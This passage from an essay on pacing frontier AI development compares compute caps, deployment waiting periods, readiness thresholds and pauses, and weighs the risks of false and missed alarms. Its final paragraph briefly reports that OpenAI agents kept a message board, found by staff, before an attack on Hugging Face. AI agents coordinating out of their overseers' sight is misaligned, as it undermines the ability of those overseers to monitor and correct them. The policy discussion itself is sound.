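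That is several times the gain from a 60-day wait. The simple formula Cotra uses suggests why the effect is so large. If algorithmic progress depends on the square root of experiment computing, a cut from 64% to 15% reduces its rate by about half. AI researchers also need computing power to run, so the total effect should be larger still. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another reason for this approach. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the company will also have expanded its research computing to make use of its faster researchers. After adjusting for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

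A cap is easier to state than a readiness threshold, but it still requires judgement. Larsen and Dean admit that "capabilities" research is hard to define. They count any work that makes models more capable, including work that also makes them safer. A cap applied too broadly could make readiness worse. If it halved the speed of both capabilities research and safeguard work, a safeguard that was three months late would be six months late. The cap therefore has to restrict safety research as little as possible, which gives a company a reason to label its other research as safety.

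Auditors would have to catch such relabelling. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) think robust audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If this means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

A waiting period requires much of the same checking. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to confirm that no hidden chips are running the barred model, and that nobody is using its public version for research and bringing the results back into the company. A company might also use a competitor's newer model. Without verified records of computing use, outsiders would have to take Anthropic's word that it had waited the 14 days.

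### The case for keeping readiness

The best reply to Westover is that a limit unconnected to safety provides no basis for deciding when to relax it. A 15% cap treats a company that has finished every safeguard the same as one that has started none, so it gives companies no reason to finish sooner. It could be too strict for models that turn out to be easy to control and far too loose for models that aren't. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as attractive because a country can speed up when it is comfortable with its security and resilience, and slow down when it isn't.

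Several of Westover's criticisms also apply only to a narrow version of the idea. Amodei's proposal covers training and internal use as well as release. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking internal deployment too, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. A readiness margin includes security, so poor protection against theft can make it negative even if the model is harmless. Because the margin is a forecast, it can turn negative a year before the capability arrives, which partly answers the worry about braking too late.

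It doesn't answer the objection about alignment. Nobody can give a date for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and a reviewer under pressure may accept an optimistic guess. That is a good reason to start with a limit that doesn't depend on any safety argument and let a developer speed up once it shows it is ready. A cap of 15% might rise to 20% once outsiders had confirmed that all the safeguards for the next capability level were in place. A failed or biased review would then do less harm, because rejecting a case would leave a company at its current speed rather than force it to stop.

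In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more in the long term. They consider the two close enough that they would support whichever was more feasible.

### Stopping altogether

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks all of this is too little. He once compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85. Even if the company goes through six more generations of models before it loses control, and nothing happens during each 14-day wait, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. The modelled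 delay to superintelligence is less than half of that. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not competitors do the same.

His argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who shares his estimate of the danger, but Amodei does not share it. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lawfare notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but that no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

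*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited halt, in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company loses at most the time it spent waiting. Such a pause seems a better test of whether competitors will cooperate than a public letter, though a company only a few months ahead might still lose its lead.

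### Whether delay gives the lead to others

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to 12 months. By that measure, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up a sixth to a third of the lead over China by the time AI research was fully automated. A computing cap that slowed American developers by a year would eliminate the lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace.

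Chinese developers might not catch up if American companies slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would then have weaker American models to learn from and fewer methods to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) questions whether a lead of a few months is the right thing to protect, since a thief could erase it overnight. He puts more weight on computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American developer may have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he converts into research about 1.9 times as fast. If the American developer cut research from 64% to 15% of its computing power while the Chinese developer stayed at 64%, the same formula implies that the American developer would still work at about 90% of the Chinese developer's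 speed, so its lead would shrink only slowly.

Parrack also points out that rushing can lose time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A planned delay of similar length might add little to the total if it prevented some of these. The weakness in his argument is that the advantage he relies on depends on export controls that keep advanced chips from China. Lifland also expects safety work to take many years and doubts that any lead is long enough for it. Both points favour using the time gained domestically to negotiate an international agreement.

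### False alarms and missed ones

An indicator can wrongly show that a developer is behind (a false alarm) or wrongly show that it is ready (a missed alarm). People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the response because they weigh these errors differently. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" next to those of underregulating it, and she thinks a society that stopped AI development would have little trouble starting again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong user wolajacy argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter that is difficult to reverse, because AI progress depends on investment and investment depends on momentum. Wolajacy also thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

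A simple calculation shows where they differ. Let p be the chance that the safeguard really will be late, M the cost of a missed alarm and F the cost of a false one. If the response would prevent the harm, a developer should act when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed alarm would do 20 times as much harm as a false one, the developer should act whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 5%. If a false alarm would do four times as much harm as a missed one, the developer should wait until that chance is above 80%.

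F depends on the response as well as on the danger. A two-week wait or a transfer of staff disrupts little and is easy to undo, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. A long halt could have the lasting effects that wolajacy fears, so it needs stronger evidence. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay, which is a small hint about how investors view the milder measures. A single day's trading has many causes, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as the start of an AI winter.

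Often nobody can read the indicator, so there is no value of p to use in the calculation. Who should bear the burden of proof then depends partly on why the indicator can't be read. If a developer has redacted the evidence, let a security test expire or refused access to an evaluator, the developer should count as not ready. The developer can usually correct this quickly and easily, and any other rule would reward secrecy.

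The same rule is harder to apply to alignment, where the evidence may not exist anywhere. Always halting when readiness is unknown would stop every developer until the science improved, which Häggström would welcome but Amodei would not accept. But if developers could simply carry on, the least understood danger would impose no limit. A workable middle course is to default to a reversible restriction, such as a computing cap or a 60-day wait, and tighten it at each new capability level where the indicator still can't be read. The developer would have to produce evidence to go faster, and those who wanted a complete halt would have to show why the restriction wasn't enough.

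Companies have to set the default before they need it. Irving observes that they tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, which fits OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after staff found the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the rule had been to stop until somebody could explain the message board, a false alarm would have delayed the test by a few days.
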